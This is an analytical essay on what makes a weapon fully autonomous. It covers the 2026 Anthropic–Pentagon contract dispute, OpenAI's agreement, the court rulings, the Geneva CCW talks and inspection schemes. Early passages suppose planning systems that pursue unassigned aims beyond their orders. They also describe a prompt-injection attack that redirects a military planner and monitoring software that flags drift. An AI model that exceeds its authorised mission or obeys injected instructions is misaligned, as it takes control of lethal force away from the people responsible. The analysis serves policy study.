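There are good reasons to call such a task a fault. People usually classify a machine by what it does when it works. A car that swerves off the road has not reached a higher level of autonomy, even though nobody told it to swerve. Lundgren and Wood's base definition of an autonomous weapon likewise refers to a weapon that is working properly. Engineers already treat unassigned aims as faults. In the design by Braga and colleagues, software would continually compare the agents' actions with the objective a human authorised and flag any drift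 for human review. They propose to measure how often the software catches the drift in a simulated exercise.

Calling it a fault when a system creates its own tasks also rightly places responsibility on the system's owner. If a planning system began its own campaign against a neighbouring country, its owner should have to explain why it was in service. A special category for machines that start their own wars might make the campaign sound like the machine's achievement.

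However, a government could call every unauthorised attack a fault and insist that it owned no fully autonomous weapons. Faults are also harder to define when a system has learned its behaviour than when engineers have written it out as rules. The harbour-seeking drone does exactly what its training rewarded, and it is faulty only compared with what its owners wanted, which they may never have written down.

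A task that looks original may come from an enemy rather than from a fault of this kind or the system's own autonomy. An enemy might hide an instruction in a document that the planner reads, an attack known as *prompt injection*, and the planner might then send its escorts to the wrong end of the strait. That task would serve none of the owners' goals, only the enemy's. Braga and colleagues cite research in which attacks on groups of cooperating agents, including false instructions and agents that impersonated others, succeeded up to 100 percent of the time when safeguards were inadequate. Investigators would have to rule out such an attack before concluding that a system had come up with a task on its own.

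It seems best to rate a system's level of autonomy by what its developers and users intend it to do, and to record separately how often it departs from that. For example, two planners might both work from a commander's orders, with one pursuing an unassigned aim in 1 mission out of 10,000 and the other doing so in 1 out of 20. They would be at the same level, but only the first could be fit for service, and only if its rare departures did little harm. A buyer or treaty inspector would learn less from seeing the second planner moved to the top level than from its rate of departures.

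The separation between intended and unintended tasks depends on honest testing, and it shouldn't last indefinitely. If a state knows that its planner invents missions in 1 case out of 20 and fields it anyway, it has chosen to risk the next invented mission. A rule could treat unassigned tasks as intended if they happen more often than a set rate and the owner keeps using the system.

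## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over fully autonomous weapons

Anthropic supplied its AI model Claude to the Pentagon on terms that ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare". In early 2026, the two sides fell out over that restriction and another on mass surveillance of Americans. The contract had therefore set a threshold for autonomy, although it was far lower than the one in the proposed definition.

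### How the talks broke down

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's military terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts this background in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the lawsuits that followed.

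On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he made formal on 3 March.

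### Anthropic's wording and reasons

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), described fully autonomous weapons as ones that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and select and engage targets automatically. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense" and did not oppose them in principle. He also called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital.

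His main objection was that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power such weapons, so using them would put American troops and civilians at risk. He added that the weapons can't be trusted to show the judgment of professional soldiers, so they need oversight and guardrails that don't yet exist. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but he said the Pentagon had not accepted.

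A small error rate can matter greatly when targets are rare. Suppose a drone's software checks 10,000 trucks, of which 50 are missile launchers, and it misjudges 1 percent of the launchers and 1 percent of the other trucks. It would identify about 50 launchers but also mistake about 100 ordinary trucks for launchers. If the drone attacked everything the software identified as a launcher, two-thirds of its attacks would hit the wrong vehicle. An officer who checked each target might catch most of these mistakes. Amodei's statement gives no error rates for Claude, so it doesn't show how far the model falls short.

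Besides citing reliability, Anthropic told the California court that giving up its usage limits would "contradict our deeply held values", so better test results might not have ended the disagreement.

Amodei draws the line at selecting and engaging targets, as the Pentagon's own directive does, and doesn't mention who creates the weapon's tasks. His wording may exclude supervised guns such as Phalanx, which the directive counts as autonomous, because a crew that can stop the gun is not out of the loop "entirely".

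### The missile question

In early December 2025, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, tested Anthropic's limits on military use with a hypothetical case in which hypersonic missiles are flying towards the United States and Claude could help to stop them. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that Amodei's answer outraged Michael. Michael later stated in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) reported that the two sides gave "starkly different accounts" of the discussion.

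Shooting down a missile kills nobody, so it is arguably not "lethal" autonomous warfare, and an officer might be supervising the system anyway. The parties could have settled this case in advance with more precise wording, using Lundgren and Wood's modules for lethality and target type to exempt missile defence explicitly. But Michael told Amodei that the Pentagon saw "no distinction" between defensive and offensive weapons, according to an email quoted in The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026).

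### Why the Pentagon refused

Hegseth had already made the Pentagon's position a general policy in a January 2026 memorandum, where he required "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. He also directed the department to buy models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", as longform.social quotes the memorandum. In February, he told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department.

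Michael gave more specific reasons in a memorandum of 2 March. He objected that Anthropic's terms would constrain the Pentagon beyond what the law requires, and that the company wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He also feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2026), he said he wanted several AI suppliers on "the same exact terms", so the Pentagon would not depend on just one.

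The evidence for these concerns varies. The California court found no sign that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage restrictions, and found that the company could not view the Pentagon's prompts or alter a model after delivering it. The concern about conflicting terms is stronger, because if three suppliers each defined autonomy differently, a commander would have to know which model was running before deciding what it could do.

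Anthropic had ruled out fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no wish to use AI to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", Fortune reported. But "human involvement" could mean no more than an officer switching the weapon on. Parnell was also describing the department's intentions, which it could change without asking a supplier.

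### What each line would exclude

| What the software does | Anthropic's line | The proposed top tier |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts strike plans for an officer to accept or reject | Allowed | Outside |
| Steers a drone into a target that its pilot selected | Allowed | Outside |
| Shoots down missiles while an officer watches and can stop it | Probably allowed | Outside |
| Searches an area and attacks any radar it finds, unsupervised | Excluded | Outside |
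| Turns "keep this strait open" into attacks and carries them out, unsupervised | Excluded | Outside, because people gave the order |
| Starts a bombing campaign for no human purpose, after nobody put it into service | Excluded | Inside |
| Invents unarmed spying missions in the same way | Not covered by the term on weapons | Inside |

An unarmed machine could meet the proposed definition without breaching Anthropic's restriction on weapons. Among armed systems, though, the proposed definition would exclude far fewer than Anthropic's restriction does. The Pentagon would have given up almost nothing by signing a contract that used the proposed definition, since a person fields and activates every weapon the Pentagon is known to want. It might still have objected in principle, because even a restriction that covers no existing weapons is an exception to "all lawful uses".

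### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" as one of the company's red lines. On its face, this red line is stricter than Anthropic's because it has no exception for weapons under human supervision.

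The published contract language is much weaker. The Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes, but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The restriction therefore depends on rules outside the contract.

A fixed prohibition would name the forbidden conduct, such as the software selecting and engaging targets without human approval, and the Pentagon would need OpenAI's consent to change it. A clause that refers to law and policy protects the supplier only as far as those rules do. The Pentagon's directive doesn't require a human in the loop, so the clause may exclude few autonomous weapons even now. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive on its own, and the White House ordered it to do so about three months after OpenAI made the agreement.

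OpenAI maintains that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen its terms. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that this appears to be wrong, based on the published language, 150 years of Supreme Court precedent and the leading treatise on American contract law. The wording partly supports OpenAI because it cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but that date appears in a sentence about testing. The sentence that restricts autonomous weapons has no date and refers only to "Department policy". On 2 March, OpenAI published additional contract language that tightened the limits on surveillance, but it announced no such change for weapons.

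Anthropic had objected to similar wording. A spokesperson said the Pentagon's final offer paired compromise language with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will", according to Fortune.

OpenAI also relies on technical safeguards. It provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software and keeps security-cleared staff involved. In its view, a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself, which the agreement doesn't allow. This restriction is a real obstacle for a drone that must work without a radio link, but less of one for a program that assigns targets to hundreds of drones from a data centre. A system that created its own campaigns could also run in a data centre.

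The two companies also differ in how easily they could detect a breach. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so its restriction depended on the Pentagon keeping its word. OpenAI says it can check independently, using software that screens the Pentagon's use of its models. Such software might flag a request to choose a target, but it could easily fail to detect whether an officer reviews the answer before a weapon fires. Detecting whether a mission came from a commander's order or from another program would be even harder.

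### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so the dispute went to two courts. One law, Section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Anthropic didn't meet that definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it due process. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei "I think we are very close here" on 4 March, the day after the formal designation. But she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

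The other law, from 2018, refers to "any person" who may manipulate a product, and challenges to it go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September, that court upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training, and reasoned that the Pentagon will keep needing new versions of Claude.

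In her dissent, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Henderson thought the law covered subversion and deceit but not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions on its product. The majority's ruling and Lin's can both stand because the two laws define the risk differently, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

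On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had still not decided on the petition on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably grant it. No later ruling appears to be public, so the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

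Neither court ruled on what makes a weapon fully autonomous. The D.C. Circuit came closest when it noted that someone could deploy Claude so that it "independently identifies and classifies an object as a military target", finds that the criteria for an attack are met, and launches a strike. Such a system would select and engage a target, probably under criteria that people supplied. The judges mentioned this example to explain why the technology is powerful and open to misuse. Their decision depended on Anthropic's power over its product and its refusal of a contract term, so it would probably have been the same if Anthropic had set a different limit.

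### Who should set the threshold

The best argument for the Pentagon is about accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a weapon, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company. A supplier that can refuse lawful uses also creates uncertainty, and *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) emphasises this "operational uncertainty" when the military depends on the supplier for its missions. An Anthropic executive had recently questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, and Michael wrote that this made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but a commander can't wait for such assurances in the middle of an operation.

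Anthropic's best argument is that a lawful use can still exceed what a product can do safely. An engine maker may refuse to certify an engine for a certain aircraft without claiming authority over the air force. Amodei made a similar point in January, when he wrote to Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail. The term "all lawful uses" also leaves much of the decision to the Pentagon, because no American law sets a threshold for autonomy and the department writes its own directive. The department can buy from someone else if it dislikes a supplier's terms, as Anthropic's lawyer argued in court, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

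Anthropic's argument justifies limits on its own product better than it justifies a threshold for the whole military. A supplier's restriction does not limit the military if a competitor will sell a similar model without it, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers to choose from. The Pentagon's argument from accountability to voters is also incomplete, because it supports a rule made by Congress at least as well as one that officials can rewrite themselves. Congress could set one threshold for every supplier, and a company that considered its model unfit for a permitted use could still decline to sell it.

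## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Congress could set one threshold for every American supplier, but setting one for several countries would take a treaty. The members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), now 128 states, have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. They held informal meetings for three years and then passed the work to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

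In September 2026, the GGE agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons and a list of measures for keeping them under human control. The description covers weapons that engage targets without an operator's intervention, whether or not they create their own tasks.

### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, calling for people to have such control over each individual attack. Delegates could then discuss what people need to know and do before a weapon fires, without first agreeing on how intelligent it must be to count as autonomous.

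Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) focused on human control in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross, partly to avoid definitions that depend on a particular technology and soon go out of date. Governments have used many variants of the phrase, such as "appropriate levels of human judgement" and "sufficient level of human involvement". According to the study, these variants share a basic concern, and the real disagreement is about how and when people should exercise control.

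The study divides the practical measures into three types:

- **limits on how people use the weapon**, including its targets, its task, its area and time of operation, and its effects, along with ways to deactivate it or make it fail safely;
- **control of the surroundings**, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians;
- **supervision**, with the power to intervene when necessary.

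Forces can combine these measures, and a strong one may partly make up for a weak one. The crew of a basic Harpy can't recall it, but they can send it over open sea for an hour instead of over a city for a day. The study's legal test is whether users can be reasonably certain about the effects of an attack and can limit them as the law requires.

A weapon that creates its own tasks would escape the limit on its task, but the other limits could still apply. For example, engineers could give an aircraft that chooses its own missions a small fuel tank and a timer that destroys it after an hour. That aircraft might do less harm than one that flies only assigned missions but has a month's fuel and no way to stop it.

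### What the Red Cross would ban

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict and autonomous weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons would remain lawful within strict limits on their targets, area, duration and situations of use.

The ICRC (2026) is particularly worried about weapons that keep learning after activation. Users may be unable to understand or predict what these weapons will do, which could make the weapons indiscriminate by nature.

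Neither ban depends on who creates the weapon's tasks. The second would cover a simple drone that attacked anyone who crossed a line, even if an officer had drawn the line and assigned the mission. An aircraft that created its own missions would probably fall under the first ban, because nobody could foresee where it would strike. It would fall outside both bans only if its missions were predictable and never aimed at people.

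The ICRC also expects users to be satisfied, when they activate a weapon, that every strike it might make will be lawful. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, argues that nobody can complete this check at activation. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military objectives. Sari divides that duty into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law, and confirming that a particular object is the right one to attack. For example, the law may allow attacks on rocket launchers, but somebody still has to establish that the vehicle ahead is a launcher and not a civilian van.

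With Harpy, people do the legal classification in advance, when they decide that hostile radars are military objectives. The munition does the other three parts after launch. No officer can finish the check at launch, since there is no particular radar to check yet. Sari concludes that if only humans could make these determinations, and only before activation, every autonomous weapon would be unlawful, which is not a result the ICRC wants.

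Sari sees three ways to handle the checks that remain after activation. The weapon could return control to a person, which would be slow. It could make the judgments itself, but current systems can't weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Or it could break off any attack that might harm civilians or their property, which is the easiest option to build but would make the weapon less useful.

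Sari's reading of the duty to verify is persuasive, but the ICRC's practical limits still apply. An officer who sends Harpy over an empty stretch of sea for an hour can be fairly sure that anything matching a hostile military radar is a lawful target, but couldn't be sure of that if Harpy spent a week over a city. The problem would be far worse in the proposed top tier. Unless engineers had settled the matter in advance, the machine would have to do all four parts of the check, including deciding which kinds of object the law allows it to attack.

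### The experts' description

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from that December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening while it carries out these tasks. "Tasks" here means those three actions, and the definition doesn't cover who decided that there should be a mission.

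A weapon can meet this description even if people set the parameters of its targets, so loading a library of enemy radars into Harpy doesn't rule it out. A weapon that a force can use only to destroy objects can also meet the description. The draft left room for states to exclude certain types of system later.

Delegates spent much of 2025 arguing about which verbs should define an autonomous weapon. The GGE dropped "identify" in May and restored it in December. According to *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025), delegates at the September session discussed wording from the ICRC on the weapon's critical functions. The choice of verbs matters because each extra one adds a step that a government could assign to a person in order to claim that its weapon is not autonomous. Sari would return to "select and engage" and treat identification as part of selection.

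The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of what its Chair, Robert in den Bosch, later told a preparatory meeting. The final description covers a system that "is capable of" engaging targets in this way. Before the adoption, according to another United Nations transcript, the Chair stated for the record that the description doesn't depend on the purpose of the design or on the system's primary function, and that the group had considered and rejected proposals to include those tests.

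The description excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack choose its timing and the specific target or group of targets. The Chair explained that a specific group might be a particular formation those people had identified. The description applies if people choose only a class of target, such as tanks of a certain model, and the system decides which ones to attack.

This is close to the Pentagon's definition, except that a weapon can count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive because of what its makers or operators intend. Under the GGE's wording, a drone with both supervised and unsupervised modes is capable of unsupervised attack, regardless of which mode its manual recommends.

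### The draft duties

The December draft holds that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed for these weapons to comply with international law. States should ensure it by several measures:

1. They keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessment of the legal obligations.
2. They limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects.
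3. They ensure that the weapon can't significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during use.
4. They make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.
5. They keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

These measures don't require a person to approve each attack. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* describes an earlier consultation at which the Chair asked whether people could exercise control indirectly, before the system selects and engages a target. When Türkiye accepted the final text, it put on record its view that references to control and judgement don't require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

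The third measure comes closest to the proposed definition, because a system that gave itself a new mission would be modifying its mission parameters. But its threshold is much lower, since it applies even if a commander fielded the weapon, launched it and assigned its first mission, and the weapon then changed that mission. Türkiye also recorded its understanding that the final text allows autonomous functions within parameters authorised by a human, including navigation and self-protection. On that reading, many derived tasks would remain permissible.

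The second and third measures work best together. Suppose a commander orders a planning system to keep a strait open, without other limits. The system could strike a mine depot on land without changing any parameter, because it has almost none to change. But the commander would already have violated the second measure, which calls for limits on targets and area. If the commander had approved only attacks on armed boats at sea, the strike on the depot would clearly violate the third.

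### A treaty with the proposed definition as its threshold

If negotiators replaced the GGE's description with the proposed definition, their treaty would cover almost nothing.

| System | GGE description | Proposed definition |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that finishes an attack on a target its pilot selected | Not covered | Not covered |
| Phalanx, in automatic mode | Covered | Not covered |
| Harpy, searching an area | Covered | Not covered |
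| V2U, if it selects targets as reported | Covered | Not covered |
| Unsupervised planner that keeps a strait open with armed drones | Covered | Not covered, because a commander gave the order |
| Automatic version of Perimeter | Probably not covered, because people had selected the targets | Not covered |
| Armed aircraft that puts itself into service and goes to war | Covered | Covered |

Only the last row would remain, and nobody has built such an aircraft, so the objection to empty categories applies in full. Neither column covers the automatic Perimeter, so a threshold based on target selection can also miss a machine that decides only when to fire, even if the result would be a nuclear war.

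The proposed threshold would cause another problem for a treaty that regulates weapons instead of banning them all. Most of the draft duties concern how people use a weapon, such as where they send it and for how long. A machine in the proposed top tier has no users, because nobody fields it, activates it or assigns it a mission. States could ban such a machine, but rules on its use would apply to nobody.

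Stop Killer Robots (2025) urged the GGE to keep a broad description as the scope of its work, and to write both bans and duties within it. A description that broad also covers ships' guns that many navies already own. This is tolerable if the treaty merely requires navies to supervise those guns and limit their use, as most presumably do already.

### A ban on the extreme case

A treaty could keep the broad description and give the definition a smaller role. In the transcript of the 3 September session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Switzerland described a "two-tier approach", with clear prohibitions for certain systems and effective regulation for others. Weapons that create their own tasks could be one item on the list of prohibitions, while Harpy and Phalanx would be regulated.

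States would give up little by accepting a ban like this. They have adopted at least one such ban before, the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which had 111 parties by May 2026. The ban would also state the principle that every military mission should come from a person, which the existing drafts only imply.

But the ban would have little practical effect. The December draft already prohibits the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires, which would rule out most machines that create their own campaigns. The only additional machines the ban would cover are those whose behaviour was predictable but served no human purpose, such as an aircraft that bombed the same empty airfield every week long after anyone had a reason to.

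A ban on use comes too late if people decide only whether to build the machine, because nobody ever decides to use it. The December draft covered an earlier stage, with a provision that states refrain from manufacturing or acquiring autonomous weapons that can't comply with the law of war. A paragraph on manufacturing would have mattered more than any other for the proposed top tier, but the Chair removed it from the draft of 3 September, explaining that some delegations could not accept "shall" and that "should" might weaken obligations states already have. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the deletion.

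Negotiators could improve the ban by dropping the building condition. The current definition stops applying once an officer switches the machine on, so a government could avoid the ban by requiring an officer to do so. A ban on weapons that can begin a mission no person has authorised would close this loophole. It would also cover a drone that an officer launched on patrol but that then left to fight a war of its own. Negotiators would still have to define "authorised", and the GGE's limits on targets, area and duration are a reasonable place to start.

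Like China's narrow ban, this one could give a false impression of progress if governments left the second tier weak.

### How inspectors could check

A treaty on autonomous weapons is difficult to verify because the feature that makes a weapon autonomous is in its software. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), a working paper for a group of scientists who favour robot arms control, considered a treaty that banned autonomous weapons but allowed remotely controlled ones. A drone that finds, tracks and prioritises targets and then waits for a person to approve the attack already has nearly everything it needs to attack alone, so converting it could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch".

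Inspectors could examine every part of such a drone and find nothing wrong. Gubrud and Altmann consider it virtually impossible to verify that the software has no autonomous option, and they expect states to reject the attempt as far too intrusive. Türkiye supported that expectation in its 2026 statement, where it insisted that nothing in the GGE's report requires states to share source code or training data.

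Gubrud and Altmann would instead check individual attacks afterwards. Their scheme works roughly as follows:

1. The operator and the commander each have a code, possibly in a physical key, without which the weapon won't work.
2. The control console records what the operator saw and did, perhaps including video of the operator's hands, up to the command to attack.
3. A "glass box", a monitoring device with openly published hardware and software, computes a *hash* of this record. A hash is a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters even one bit of the record. The box stores the hash with the time of the command.
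4. The console sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fired.
5. Inspectors collect the hashes and times during regular visits. The state keeps the records themselves, so the inspectors learn nothing useful about its tactics.
6. If an attack looks suspicious, the treaty organisation asks for the record and checks it against the hash.

If the console logged a command at 14:02:07 and the weapon fired at 14:02:09, the command could have caused the shot. Had the weapon fired at 14:02:05, the state would have to explain why it fired before the recorded command.

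The scheme is clever, but Gubrud and Altmann call it a conceptual sketch. It can prove that somebody gave a command, but not that they exercised judgement. An operator who approved every recommendation within half a second would leave perfect records. The scheme also depends on states registering their weapons, and a secret fleet would carry no glass boxes. It is hardest to apply to the weapons that armies most want to make autonomous, because a drone that has to fight without a radio link couldn't receive the command that the scheme is meant to record.

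Inspectors looking for self-created tasks would need records that start earlier, with the mission. Engineers could extend the scheme by having a commander log each order with its permitted targets, area and expiry date, and by linking every later attack to an order.

| What the records show | What inspectors could conclude |
|---|---|
| An order that clearly covers the attack | A person assigned the task, or at least authorised it |
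| An order so vague that it covers almost anything | The task may be derived, but the records can't show whether the commander would have wanted it |
| An order that had expired or that someone had cancelled | The system may have continued by itself, or the cancellation may not have reached it |
| No order | The system may have created the task, but tampering, lost records or an enemy's intrusion could look the same |

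A system in the proposed top tier would leave the last kind of record after every attack. Inspectors could therefore identify it fairly easily once it had started fighting, but they would have little evidence before then, when identifying it would be more useful. The most direct test would be to cancel a system's orders in a simulator and see which tasks it kept, but this requires access to its software, which states refuse to give.

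Gubrud and Altmann also argue that a militarily useful autonomous weapon would need extensive testing, which a state would struggle to conceal. That is likely for swarms of armed drones, which need test ranges and airspace. The argument is weaker for a program that plans campaigns, because it can practise in a data centre, and satellite images would show only the building.

A ban can still work when verification is weak, though. States have regularly respected the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers without formal inspection. The temptation to cheat depends on how useful the weapon is, and few governments would gain from a machine that acted without regard to their purposes. A ban on the proposed top tier might hold for that reason alone. A ban on Harpy would be less secure because governments have more use for it.

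The GGE's draft calls for internal investigations of incidents and encourages states to exchange information about how they review new weapons. It does not provide for international inspections.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Under its mandate, the GGE's previous task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW High Contracting Parties, 2025). The CCW's members then had to decide whether to turn the elements into a treaty. They met in Geneva from 16 November for a Review Conference, which they hold about every five years.

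Support for negotiations was broad. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the GGE's text, 66 of them CCW members. Jurist reported that the campaign's count of states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one reached 98 during the conference.

The United States wanted a nonbinding document, which it argued states could apply without waiting for ratification and update as technology changed. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians. Russia maintained that the existing law of war covers these weapons. Most participating governments replied that the drafters of that law never had automated targeting decisions in mind.

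In 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the adopted final document, a comparison of the proposals shows how far apart they were:

| Proposal | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 meeting of CCW members | 25 days in 2027 |
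| Compromise in a conference paper | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument whose legal nature remains open | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened step by step in the last hours. On Friday afternoon, the text on the screen proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand. This became a "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then one with "binding and non-binding elements".

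The draft at about two in the morning no longer promised a treaty, but it would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of the Russian delegation had reportedly said that it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. By half past three, the text no longer contained either phrase, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

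Under the new two-year mandate, the GGE will start from the September elements, which the conference endorsed. The group will examine how existing law applies, which measures would help states follow it, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. It must also recommend whether members should adopt the result as a binding protocol. Its first session begins on 1 March 2027.

Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are understandable, because the GGE now has to write an instrument instead of a list of elements, but Russia or the United States can still veto a binding one in 2028. The conference was so divided that it never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

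The ICRC had already complained that the September elements mostly restate general principles of law. The elements include neither of its two bans, although it found wide support for banning unpredictable weapons. Those bans would affect weapons that armies have or want, so they will be harder to obtain by consensus than a ban on the proposed top tier, systems that create their own tasks. If the talks stall, a top-tier ban could look attractive because every state can sign it. It would be worth having alongside the ICRC's bans but would be a poor replacement for them.

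The starting point for 2027 is still engagement without an operator's intervention. A higher threshold remains possible, since Türkiye noted that the description is "without prejudice to future understandings". States that want a treaty can also negotiate outside the CCW, as Løvold expects. In October, a UN General Assembly committee, which needs only a majority, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging CCW members to move to negotiations. Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. A treaty without these countries could have a clear threshold and real duties, but it would bind only the states that joined.

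### Summits and the Manchester Compact

Leaders have made broader promises outside Geneva. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported. No written statement from their meeting contained that agreement. Involvement is also weaker than control, because an officer who launches a Harpy is involved in whatever it later attacks, even without choosing the target.

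On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, which is closer to the proposed top tier than to the Geneva description. But the proposal covers AI in general, so it would not by itself determine whether a person must approve each attack, assign each mission or only decide to build the machine.
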